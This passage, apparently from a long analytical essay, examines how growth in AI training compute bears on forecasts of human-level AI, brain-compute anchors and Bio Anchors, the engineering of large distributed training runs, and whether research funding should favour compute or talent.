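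Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose people believed that over five years compute had grown tenfold and algorithms had improved a thousandfold, so capability had grown 10,000-fold. Suppose also that human-level AI requires another 10,000-fold increase. They then learn that compute grew a thousandfold. The last two columns show how long human-level AI would take if algorithms kept improving at the revised rate.

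| Reading | Compute | Algorithms | Capability | Years left if compute keeps growing 1,000-fold every five years | Years left if it slows to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10× | 1,000× | 10,000× | – | 5 |
| Optimistic | 1,000× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Garfinkel's | 1,000× | 10× | 10,000× | 5 | 10 |
| Split evenly | 1,000× | 100× | 100,000× | 3 | 5 |

On Garfinkel's reading, human-level AI is still five years away if compute keeps growing at its current pace, because lower returns on compute only cancel out the faster growth. If compute growth also slows, human-level AI is further away, because compute drove most of the progress and algorithms are improving too slowly to make up the difference. But if the surprise is split evenly between the two terms, a slowdown puts the date exactly where it was before.

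### How precisely people can observe capability

Garfinkel's reading therefore assumes that people already knew how capable AI was. *On AI and Compute* disputes this because nobody has a good scale for capability. When compute turns out to be much higher than expected, part of the explanation could be that existing systems are more capable than they look. The post accepts that the default should be to lower estimates of how good the algorithms are, and claims only "some leeway" to raise estimates of capability.

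The post's own example suggests that the leeway is small. The post puts AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird, based on the number of neurons in the cortex, so more impressive results should come as systems approach the human number. A commenter answered that blackbirds are vastly more impressive than AlphaZero, because they cope with the real world instead of a board with a few legal moves and can't play millions of practice games first. The post's writer shared the preference for the blackbird, but compared training to evolution, which also took an enormous number of trials. If the commenter is right, AlphaZero got less out of a blackbird's worth of compute than a blackbird does, which is what Garfinkel's reading implies.

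Another commenter asked whether the writer would agree with Garfinkel if researchers had a measure of progress that they trusted more than compute, and knew what score would correspond to human-level AI. The writer said yes, provided that researchers had roughly known the current score and how fast it was rising before OpenAI published its chart.

The commenter claimed that a researcher's intuitions already provide something like this measure. Experts don't judge a result only by how impressive it sounds. When Uber's researchers announced a very high score on the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, many in the field discounted it because of the assumptions built into the method. The commenter trusted forecasts that extrapolate from such judgements more than forecasts based on compute alone, and concluded that if these forecasters hadn't known how fast compute was growing, the chart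 should make you lengthen their estimates of the time until powerful AI.

This seems right, and it explains why sensible people drew opposite conclusions from the same chart. People who extrapolated from what AI could do each year learned that this progress had relied on larger and less sustainable increases in compute than they had thought. Others were waiting for computers to reach some fixed amount of compute, and the chart showed that this would happen sooner than they had expected.

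### Counting the compute in a brain

Garfinkel discussed the fixed-target argument in a footnote, as one way to rescue the optimistic reading. He thought it would need three things to be true:

1. We can estimate the minimum compute for a system that does what a human brain does, using evidence other than the current returns on compute.
2. That much compute will become available before its growth runs into limits.
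3. Having it is nearly enough to quickly train systems that can do a large portion of what people can do.

He thought it very difficult to make a compelling case for all three. Even if someone made that case, the chart would only bring the date forward, for instance from ten years away to five. It wouldn't much help someone who doubted that such a target existed.

Carey had already worked out some candidate targets in July 2018, including the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years of childhood. That much compute should be enough for an AI system to solve the range of problems an 18-year-old can solve, if it learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge.

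AI systems learn more slowly than people, so Carey added a higher target. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, a person would take about 285 years to play that many. The target is the compute needed to simulate a brain for 285 years, about 16 times as much as for a childhood.

Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The estimates Carey used, from a collection by AI Impacts, range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, depending mostly on how much biological detail a simulation of the brain has to include. The table also includes an estimate of 10^16 that *On AI and Compute* takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

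| Brain estimate | Operations a second | 18 years (FLOP) | 285 years (FLOP) | First known run above the 18-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017, by OpenAI's count |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Median of the collection | 10^18 | 6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026, by Parekh's estimate |
| Simulating the brain's chemistry | 10^25 | 6 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^34 | None |

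Carey took the median to be the compute needed to simulate each neuron's electrical behaviour. But his inputs for that simulation multiply to 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second (10^11 neurons at 1.2 million each), about an eighth of the median. This error is small compared with a range of more than eleven orders of magnitude.

Carey's last target was the evolution of brains. Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years, at 1 to 10^10 operations per second per neuron, would take 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end is more than fourteen orders of magnitude beyond any known training run. He thought AGI would be easier than this because human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm rather than rediscover it by simulated evolution.

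He was unsure whether AGI would fall above or below the 285-year target. Learning to do everything should take more examples than learning Go, but AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, and the original AlphaGo had needed about a tenth as many games because it learned from human players first. A brain may also do much less useful computation than it takes to simulate one. *On AI and Compute* makes the same point and therefore prefers the two lowest estimates, which come from comparing parts of the brain with programs that do similar jobs, such as the retina with machine-vision software. A commenter objected that you can't simply multiply up from one small, fairly separate part to a whole brain, since so much of the work is in the connections.

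If the 2018 trend had continued, the largest training run would have passed Carey's median childhood target by about the spring of 2021, but this didn't happen until 2026. *On AI and Compute* was more accurate about its lower target. It predicted that someone would reach that target within five years of March 2019 even if growth slowed, and GPT-4 passed it after four.

What happened at these targets counts against the third condition. GPT-4 was trained with more compute than Kurzweil's figure implies for a childhood, but it could not do most of the things an 18-year-old can. Nothing special happened when GPT-6 Astra passed the median target, and by then Anthropic was releasing leading models trained with less than a fifth as much compute. *On AI and Compute* had predicted that developers would reach a brain's worth of compute and then have to wait for better algorithms.

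The best-known forecast of this kind is the 2020 "Biological Anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra combined six estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, which together span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. She then estimated when growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make training such a system affordable, and got a median date in the 2050s.

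Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed, based largely on Hernandez and Brown's measurements of image networks, that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%. Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

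Astral Codex Ten describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would cut the 22 years to 13. So even in a forecast built around a compute target, the date depended mostly on algorithms, which the 2018 chart didn't measure.

With both corrections, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030. This date agrees with current opinion, but that can't confirm the target itself, because nobody has built AGI yet. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Garfinkel's first condition is no better supported than it was in 2018.

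### What happened to capability

Compute growth slowed, as Garfinkel and Carey expected, at almost the same time as they were writing. Garfinkel was also right that AGI would still be a long way off when growth slowed.

But AI progress did not slow at the same time. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

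In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

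The biggest surprises were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

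Todd's list is short and partly a review of his own predictions, of which only five were formal. Three of the five results fell within his stated range, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he predicted. Other forecasters have done better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about right on a test of AI research engineering, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The large errors were mostly underestimates of progress.

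Progress has also been uneven. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. Brockman's definition of AGI requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and such systems, if widely used, should have had large effects on both. He gave no date for "near-term AGI," so nobody can score it exactly, but eight years later it had not arrived in the form he described to Congress.

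### How much credit the optimistic reading deserves

The optimistic reading's conclusion was mostly right. Systems far more capable than those of 2018 came soon, and sooner than most experts expected. Anyone who took Garfinkel's reading as a forecast would have been surprised, although he made it conditional on no major changes, and there were several.

The reasoning behind the conclusion holds up less well. If the 2018 trend had continued, someone would have trained a model with as much compute as Grok 4 by about March 2021, more than four years before xAI released Grok 4. Compute grew more slowly than that and AI still reached its current abilities, so those abilities did not depend on the 2018 growth rate.

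Better algorithms made up for much of the slowdown in compute growth. From 2012 to 2018, the compute in the largest runs grew about 11.5-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown's measurements put efficiency growth at 1.7-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 19-fold a year. Since 2020, compute has grown fivefold a year and efficiency roughly threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the efficiency figures come from different tasks, but growth in effective compute seems to have slowed far less than growth in compute. Garfinkel's expectation of a slowdown depended on algorithmic progress not making up for slower compute growth.

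Growth in compute may have contributed to those algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithmic progress would have looked slower without the boom in data centres. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it would have. If so, the optimists were right that scaling up mattered a great deal, though they were wrong about the rate.

The forecasting errors of the past two years are weak evidence for or against the 2018 argument, because forecasters had known about the growth in compute for years. Todd gives several reasons for his own mistakes, none of which is about how fast training compute was growing. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He expected a bigger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, since going from 2%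 to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had named four drivers of progress in 2025: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and the software that lets models act as agents. Only the first two add to the training compute that OpenAI's chart measured.

By late 2026, Garfinkel's own reasoning could support the optimists. The largest known training run used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4, while capability had risen faster than most people expected. If compute grew more slowly than expected and capability grew faster, then each unit of compute achieved more than expected, and progress depends less on compute growth that can't last. This argument holds only if the largest run is the right measure of compute. If the gains came from developers' fast-growing total spending on compute, progress still depends on those budgets continuing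 to multiply.

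## The case for running AI research as large-scale engineering

The growth in training compute has also served as advice about how to run a laboratory. The argument goes like this:

1. AI systems get better with scale.
2. Scale has grown mostly because people made more chips work together.
3. Engineering that makes larger runs possible is therefore research progress in its own right.
4. So money and people should go to that engineering first.

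### Where the argument comes from

Amodei and Hernandez asserted in 2018 that more compute leads to better performance, and later work on scaling laws confirmed this for prediction error. The best-known historical argument for this view is Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

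The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton wrote that each time, human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

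Sutton, though, was advising researchers on which methods to choose, not telling them to run the largest experiment they could afford. He reasoned that computation keeps getting cheaper, so massively more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A researcher who believes this could pick a method that scales, test it on a small machine and wait. The compute on OpenAI's chart grew much faster than prices fell, because people bought more chips. Sutton's essay supports large-scale engineering only if you also believe that scale is worth paying for before it gets cheap.

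Amodei did believe that. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It said that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long you train
- a training goal that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning a reward
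- two technical matters, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the calculation numerically stable

Amodei called this basically the same hypothesis as Sutton's, but it is closer to a plan for a laboratory, because someone has to collect the data, keep training numerically stable and keep the machines running for months. It also covers more than chips, since two of the seven items concern data.

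OpenAI claims that scale came mostly from using more chips together, and the appendix to its 2018 analysis has enough detail to check this for two systems. The table compares them with AlexNet, using a logarithmic scale in the last column. Xception is an image network from Google.

| System | Number of chips | Speed of each chip | Length of run | Share of growth from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
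| Xception | 30× | 5.4× | 5.5× | 50% |
| Architecture search | 400× | 2.7× | 5.1× | 70% |

Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of the growth in training compute for frontier models since 2018 came from using more chips, and another third from longer training runs. Longer runs take engineering too, because a machine with thousands of parts has to keep working. So it is about right to say that most of the growth came from more chips in the years OpenAI studied, and roughly right to say that most of it has depended on engineering since then, if longer runs are included.

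Sevilla and colleagues came closest to the conclusion about money and people when they wrote that leading research had become synonymous with access to large computing budgets and "expertise to leverage them". But they measured how much compute researchers used, not how much systems improved per engineer or dollar. Their remark describes what it takes to train the largest models and doesn't show that other research would have achieved less.

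This engineering can fairly be called research, because the methods that let researchers use more chips from 2016 onward made new experiments possible. The argument that it should therefore get priority is weaker, because even if it explains most past progress, it may not be the best use of additional funding. That depends on what else the money could buy, and on whether the goal is the best model this year or the most progress across the field.

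Fortune (2026) reported in February that even Amodei was spending more cautiously than the big cloud companies, because a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic.

### Training one model on thousands of chips

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. With Adam, the usual method for adjusting parameters, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its correction, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training the model takes at least 81 H100s, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

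Developers divide the work in several ways at once. They split the data, so that many copies of the model each process different examples. They split the layers, so that each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers. They split the matrices, the large tables of parameters inside each layer, so that several chips each do part of one multiplication.

Each split has its own limit. Splitting the data means using larger batches, which bring the diminishing returns that held back runs before 2016. In December 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI put this into formulas in "An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training". To reach a given performance with batches of *B* examples takes roughly

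updates = S × (1 + K/B)

examples = E × (1 + B/K)

Here S is the minimum number of updates, E is the minimum number of examples, and K is the critical batch size. If you add chips in proportion to the batch size, the number of updates determines the training time and the number of examples determines the compute.

| Batch size | Training time, relative to the minimum | Compute, relative to the minimum |
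|---|---|---|
| One tenth of K | 11× | 1.1× |
| K | 2× | 2× |
| Ten times K | 1.1× | 11× |

Going from the first row to the second takes ten times as many chips and makes training 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase in chips makes training only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much compute. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size was much larger for harder tasks, ranging from thousands of images in simple image recognition to millions of game positions in Dota 2. This helps explain how researchers could keep making good use of more chips as they moved on to harder problems.

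Splitting the layers leaves chips idle. The last group can do nothing until the first piece of a batch has passed through all the earlier groups, and the first group runs out of work before the others do. If there are *p* groups and you cut each batch into *m* pieces, each chip is idle for a share of the time equal to

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 35 groups and 35 pieces, that is 49%. With 240 pieces, it falls to 12%, but more pieces usually mean a larger batch, which runs into the other limit.

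Splitting the matrices requires the most communication, because chips must combine their partial results within every layer. Developers therefore usually split a matrix only among chips inside one server, where connections are fastest.

Lohn and Musser describe how the developers of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, combined all three. The developers split the layers across 35 servers and each layer across the eight GPUs in a server, so one copy of the model took 280 GPUs. Eight copies ran at once on different data, for a total of 2,240 GPUs. Lohn and Musser give the total as 4,480, which is probably the size of the whole supercomputer.

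Meta's 2024 paper "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes a larger run in unusual detail. The biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta split each matrix across 8 GPUs and the layers into 16 groups, so each copy of the model used 128 GPUs, and ran 128 copies at once.

Utilisation was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, with the same batch of 16 million tokens, so doubling the number of chips made training about 1.9 times as fast. In a later stage with much longer passages of text, utilisation was 38%. These figures are slightly better than the 33% that OpenAI assumed for the much smaller runs of 2012 to 2017.

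Over one 54-day period, Meta's run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to do significant work only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of the time training.

The chips were fairly reliable, averaging one unexpected stop per GPU every six years. But they work in step, so one failure can stop them all. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour.

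Developers regularly save the state of the model so that a failure doesn't force them to start from the beginning. A standard rule from the 1970s is to save about every √(2sf) minutes, where *s* is the number of minutes a save takes and *f* is the average number of minutes between failures. If saving takes one minute and a failure comes every three hours, the best interval is 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 10% of the run. With a failure every half hour, the interval drops to 8 minutes and the loss rises to about a quarter. A developer who wants to use six times as many chips therefore has to make saving faster or let the run continue around a broken part, besides buying the chips.

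The other part of the engineering is deciding what to train, since a run this size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. Meta trained a series of small models, using at most 10^22 FLOP each, and extrapolated the results to nearly 4,000 times as much compute. From this it estimated that it should train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it trained one with 405 billion on 15.6 trillion. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

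These trials make a big run much less of a gamble, though they predict loss better than they predict any particular skill.

### How the work has changed

Three people wrote the AlexNet paper in 2012. Eight wrote the transformer paper in 2017, 31 wrote the GPT-3 paper in 2020, and the Llama 3 paper of 2024 lists more than 500. Some of this growth comes from crediting people more generously, and a paper about a family of models has more contributors than one about a single idea. But training Llama 3 also required specialists in networks, storage and chip failures, who were not needed to train AlexNet on two GPUs.

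Companies now train nearly all the largest models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

The leading AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments and other development rather than for their largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on this work in 2024 as on the final training runs of its released models. These companies do research on an industrial scale, but they run many experiments rather than putting everything into one enormous run.

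AI systems have begun to do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is a study of how the company's own researchers use coding agents, programs that carry out computing tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

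| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Engineers used to spend a lot of time watching long runs for problems, so automating most of that work matters. Agents have more trouble with the software that makes many chips work together efficiently, and people still have to write much of it.

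The agents also need a lot of compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that experiments per researcher in mid-August were at their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped office hours for technical problems because agents handled most of them. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

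If this continues, engineering will depend less on how many engineers a laboratory can hire and more on how much compute it can give its agents. It is too early to say how far this shift has gone. More experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries. METR (2026) wrote in July that there were many credible claims that AI was accelerating research on algorithms, but that it was hard to tell by how much.

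### Brooks on where the human effort goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argued that Sutton had counted only one kind of human ingenuity. People no longer wrote rules for recognising a cat, but they still put human knowledge into the system by designing the network, choosing the training method and labelling the data.

His first example was the convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. People had built into it the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making the network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Networks lacked other knowledge, and made mistakes as a result. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because stop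 signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Brooks also objected to the cost. Only very large companies could pay for the largest networks, and he didn't think that was a sustainable way to make progress. Moore's law was slowing down, and some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was increasing from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chips designed for particular networks would save power, but people would have to design new ones for new problems.

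Later evidence favours Sutton's view that a network can learn the knowledge people used to build in, though this takes far more data and compute, as Brooks predicted. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which has much less knowledge of images built in than a convolutional network. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

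Brooks was too pessimistic about hardware. The chips that developers use for the largest models have doubled in rated speed about every two years since 2018, though some of that gain comes from less precise arithmetic. Companies have also kept up the spending for much longer than he expected.

Brooks's point about human effort has held up best of his arguments, and on balance it supports the case for large-scale engineering. He was right that people have to work out how to use more computation, whereas Sutton's essay can give the impression that they only have to wait for it. The Llama 3 run shows how much work using it takes.

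### Talent or compute

If large-scale engineering is the best way to make progress, you might expect researchers to say that they need more compute. CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about this, mainly in June 2022, and published the survey in 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed results from 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

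| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your budget doubled | 52% | about a fifth | about a fifth |

Researchers also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Forty-three percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, although 76% had to revise one at least sometimes.

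Respondents thought compute would matter less in the next decade than it had in the past one. Asked about the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress, a larger share than for any other factor. For the next decade, that share fell to 40%, while the share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%.

These answers are good evidence that most AI researchers in 2022 did not see compute as their main problem, but much weaker evidence about the leading developers. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey were academics, and only 84 worked at companies with more than 500 employees. The responses also came from a pool of about 31,000 researchers CSET identified, so the people who answered may not be typical.

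Even in the survey, the researchers who used the most compute were more worried about getting enough of it, and more often put it first when asked how they would spend extra money. A preference for talent also doesn't count against engineering, because the 52% who would spend first on talent include those who would hire "more programmers or engineers", the people large training runs need.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues, by contrast, that the leading laboratories have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. Its main evidence is a remark by a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster" with ten times as much compute. If the same relationship holds at other scales, each doubling of compute would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6.

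That is a guess from one person whose work depends on getting compute. The magazine also guessed that experiments took only about 10% of a laboratory's compute, far below Epoch AI's estimate of roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. But the leading developers' spending is consistent with the claim that experiments are very valuable to them. The survey and the Gemini researcher can both be right, because a university group with a few GPUs and a company with a million are limited by different things.

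In 2022, Lohn and Musser used similar reasoning to advise the American government to spend more on AI education, admit more skilled immigrants and teach researchers to work with AI infrastructure, rather than just buy computing power. They argued that developing better algorithms and better ways to split work across chips takes more human expertise than buying hardware does.

Lohn and Musser gave this advice partly because they expected growth in compute to slow and algorithms to become the main source of progress, but compute grew much more than they expected. Most of the advice still holds. A country that wants to train larger models needs people who can run a cluster of 100,000 chips as well as people who can work without one. Lohn and Musser also specifically recommended work on distributed systems, the study of how many machines work together.

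Musser (2023) went further in a newspaper article, warning against policies that suited only "a few important but anomalous language models" and not the AI field as a whole. That was a reasonable description of the field in the survey, but it no longer captures where AI's effects come from, because those few models became the industry's main products. A government needs different policies to support researchers in general than to influence the most capable systems.

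### Cheap discoveries and an age of research

Some of the most important results in AI took very little compute. OpenAI's 2018 appendix lists 0.018 petaflop/s-days for the 2014 translation system that introduced attention, the transformer's central mechanism. This was about a fifth of what VGG needed in the same year. The appendix lists under 0.006 for the first generative adversarial network, a type of system that learns to produce realistic images.

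Lohn and Musser add the example of the protein-folding program AlphaFold, which trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs. They put the cost at tens of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for GPT-3.

Ilya Sutskever made a broader version of this case in November 2025. He had co-written the AlexNet paper and argued in 2019 that OpenAI should spend billions on computing, and by 2025 he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

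Companies liked scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. Adding data and compute to the pretraining recipe reliably produced something better, whereas researchers sent to look for a new idea might find nothing. But the supply of text was finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Models were still dramatically worse than people at applying what they had learned to new situations, and he thought fixing this would take new ideas.

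He pointed out that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. In his view, a researcher needs some compute to test an idea, but not necessarily the largest amount ever used. He accepted that more compute helps in building the best system, especially when everyone uses the same methods.

Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as it succeeded at larger and larger scales. A company with fifty ideas and too little compute, he said, might not be able to tell which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed with the history but said that his company had raised $3 billion and that rivals spent much of their larger budgets on serving users and developing products. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever said that OpenAI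 had to divide this among many more projects.

Patel's reply is persuasive about how researchers choose among ideas. A list of breakthroughs made with little compute leaves out the many ideas that looked good in small experiments and then failed. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a small test would have shown only part of it. But none of this explains where the ideas come from. Sutskever said there were now more companies than ideas, because scaling had led everyone to do the same thing.

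His dates don't match the growth in compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2018, in his age of research, and about fivefold a year in his age of scaling. Around 2020, developers arrived at a method they could simply scale up. Before then, researchers had scaled up faster, but with a succession of different methods.

Events since 2024 partly support him. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it examined as in the two before. The growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So a new method improved capabilities more than further scaling of the old one.

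Amodei gave Patel a different account of the same events in February 2026. He said that reinforcement learning was scaling just as pretraining had, and that results on many tasks were improving steadily with the logarithm of training time. He compared narrow practice on mathematics contests to GPT-1, which was trained on a small range of text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and did much better, and he expected a similar improvement from broader reinforcement learning. He agreed that models need far more examples than people do, and called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

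Patel raised an objection that he paraphrased from Sutton, who is sceptical of language models. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. If that is right, the developers who cite "The Bitter Lesson" are scaling the wrong method.

Both Sutskever and Amodei could be right about reasoning models, because someone had to find the method before anyone could scale it. They disagree mainly about how soon developers will need another new method. Neither is neutral, since Sutskever was competing with less compute than his rivals and Amodei runs a company that spends billions on it. Even on Sutskever's account, researchers will test their ideas on large machines, so they will still need engineers.

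### Who is left out

OpenAI saw early on that doing AI research as large-scale engineering would exclude some researchers. It called for more academic funding in the 2019 addendum, and also urged the US government to set up dedicated computing clusters where universities and companies could jointly test the performance and safety of AI systems. Brooks had complained that spring that the cost was already more than even large university departments could afford.

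Universities are also unequal among themselves. Gelles and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ahmed and Wahed, which found that elite universities had crowded out less prestigious ones at the top AI conferences since 2012, partly because of unequal access to compute. Other research they cite found that the range of topics in AI papers was narrowing and that leading deep-learning academics tended to move to industry.

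CSET's survey found a smaller gap than these studies suggest. Academics reported spending less on compute than industry researchers, but using about as many GPU-hours on their most demanding project. GPU-hours don't account for how fast the GPU is, so academics may still have done much less computation. They were more likely to say that their compute needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about compute over the next decade. Most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

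The survey included few people from the frontier companies, which have far more compute than public programs provide. In the United States, the main public effort is the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024. CSET estimated that the pilot's first six computing resources had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 350 times as many.

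The pilot also got only part of those machines' time. CSET put the pilot's total allocation, shared among all its users, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, but less than a hundredth of that used to train Grok 4.

Europe has since opened larger public machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which entered full service in 2025, has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000, but AI researchers share it with many other sciences. Either machine could train a model well beyond GPT-3, but both are far smaller than the largest company sites, one of which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

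CSET warned that providing public computing on a large scale could widen the gap between researchers with the most compute and those with the least, because those who already use a lot are the ones who most want more. A small university may need someone who knows how to use a cluster before it can benefit from one. Survey respondents generally liked the idea of a national computing resource, but more of them wanted grants, which they could spend on people.

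Some academics see an opportunity in the shortage. In a 2023 paper, "Choose Your Weapon", Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis advised colleagues who couldn't compete on scale to analyse existing models, build small ones, work on specialised applications, or try ideas that companies would consider too unlikely to succeed. Gelles and colleagues list several cases where researchers later reproduced industry laboratories' work at lower cost or with fewer parameters.

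University researchers have contributed to large-scale engineering itself. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation so that a GPU spends less time moving data in and out of memory. They could develop and test it on a handful of GPUs, and developers of very large models soon adopted it.

A shortage of compute steers researchers towards neglected questions, but it also stops them from checking claims about the largest models or studying behaviour that appears only at that scale. For that work, they need access to models that others have trained, and Lohn and Musser recommended that governments press the owners to give vetted outsiders access.
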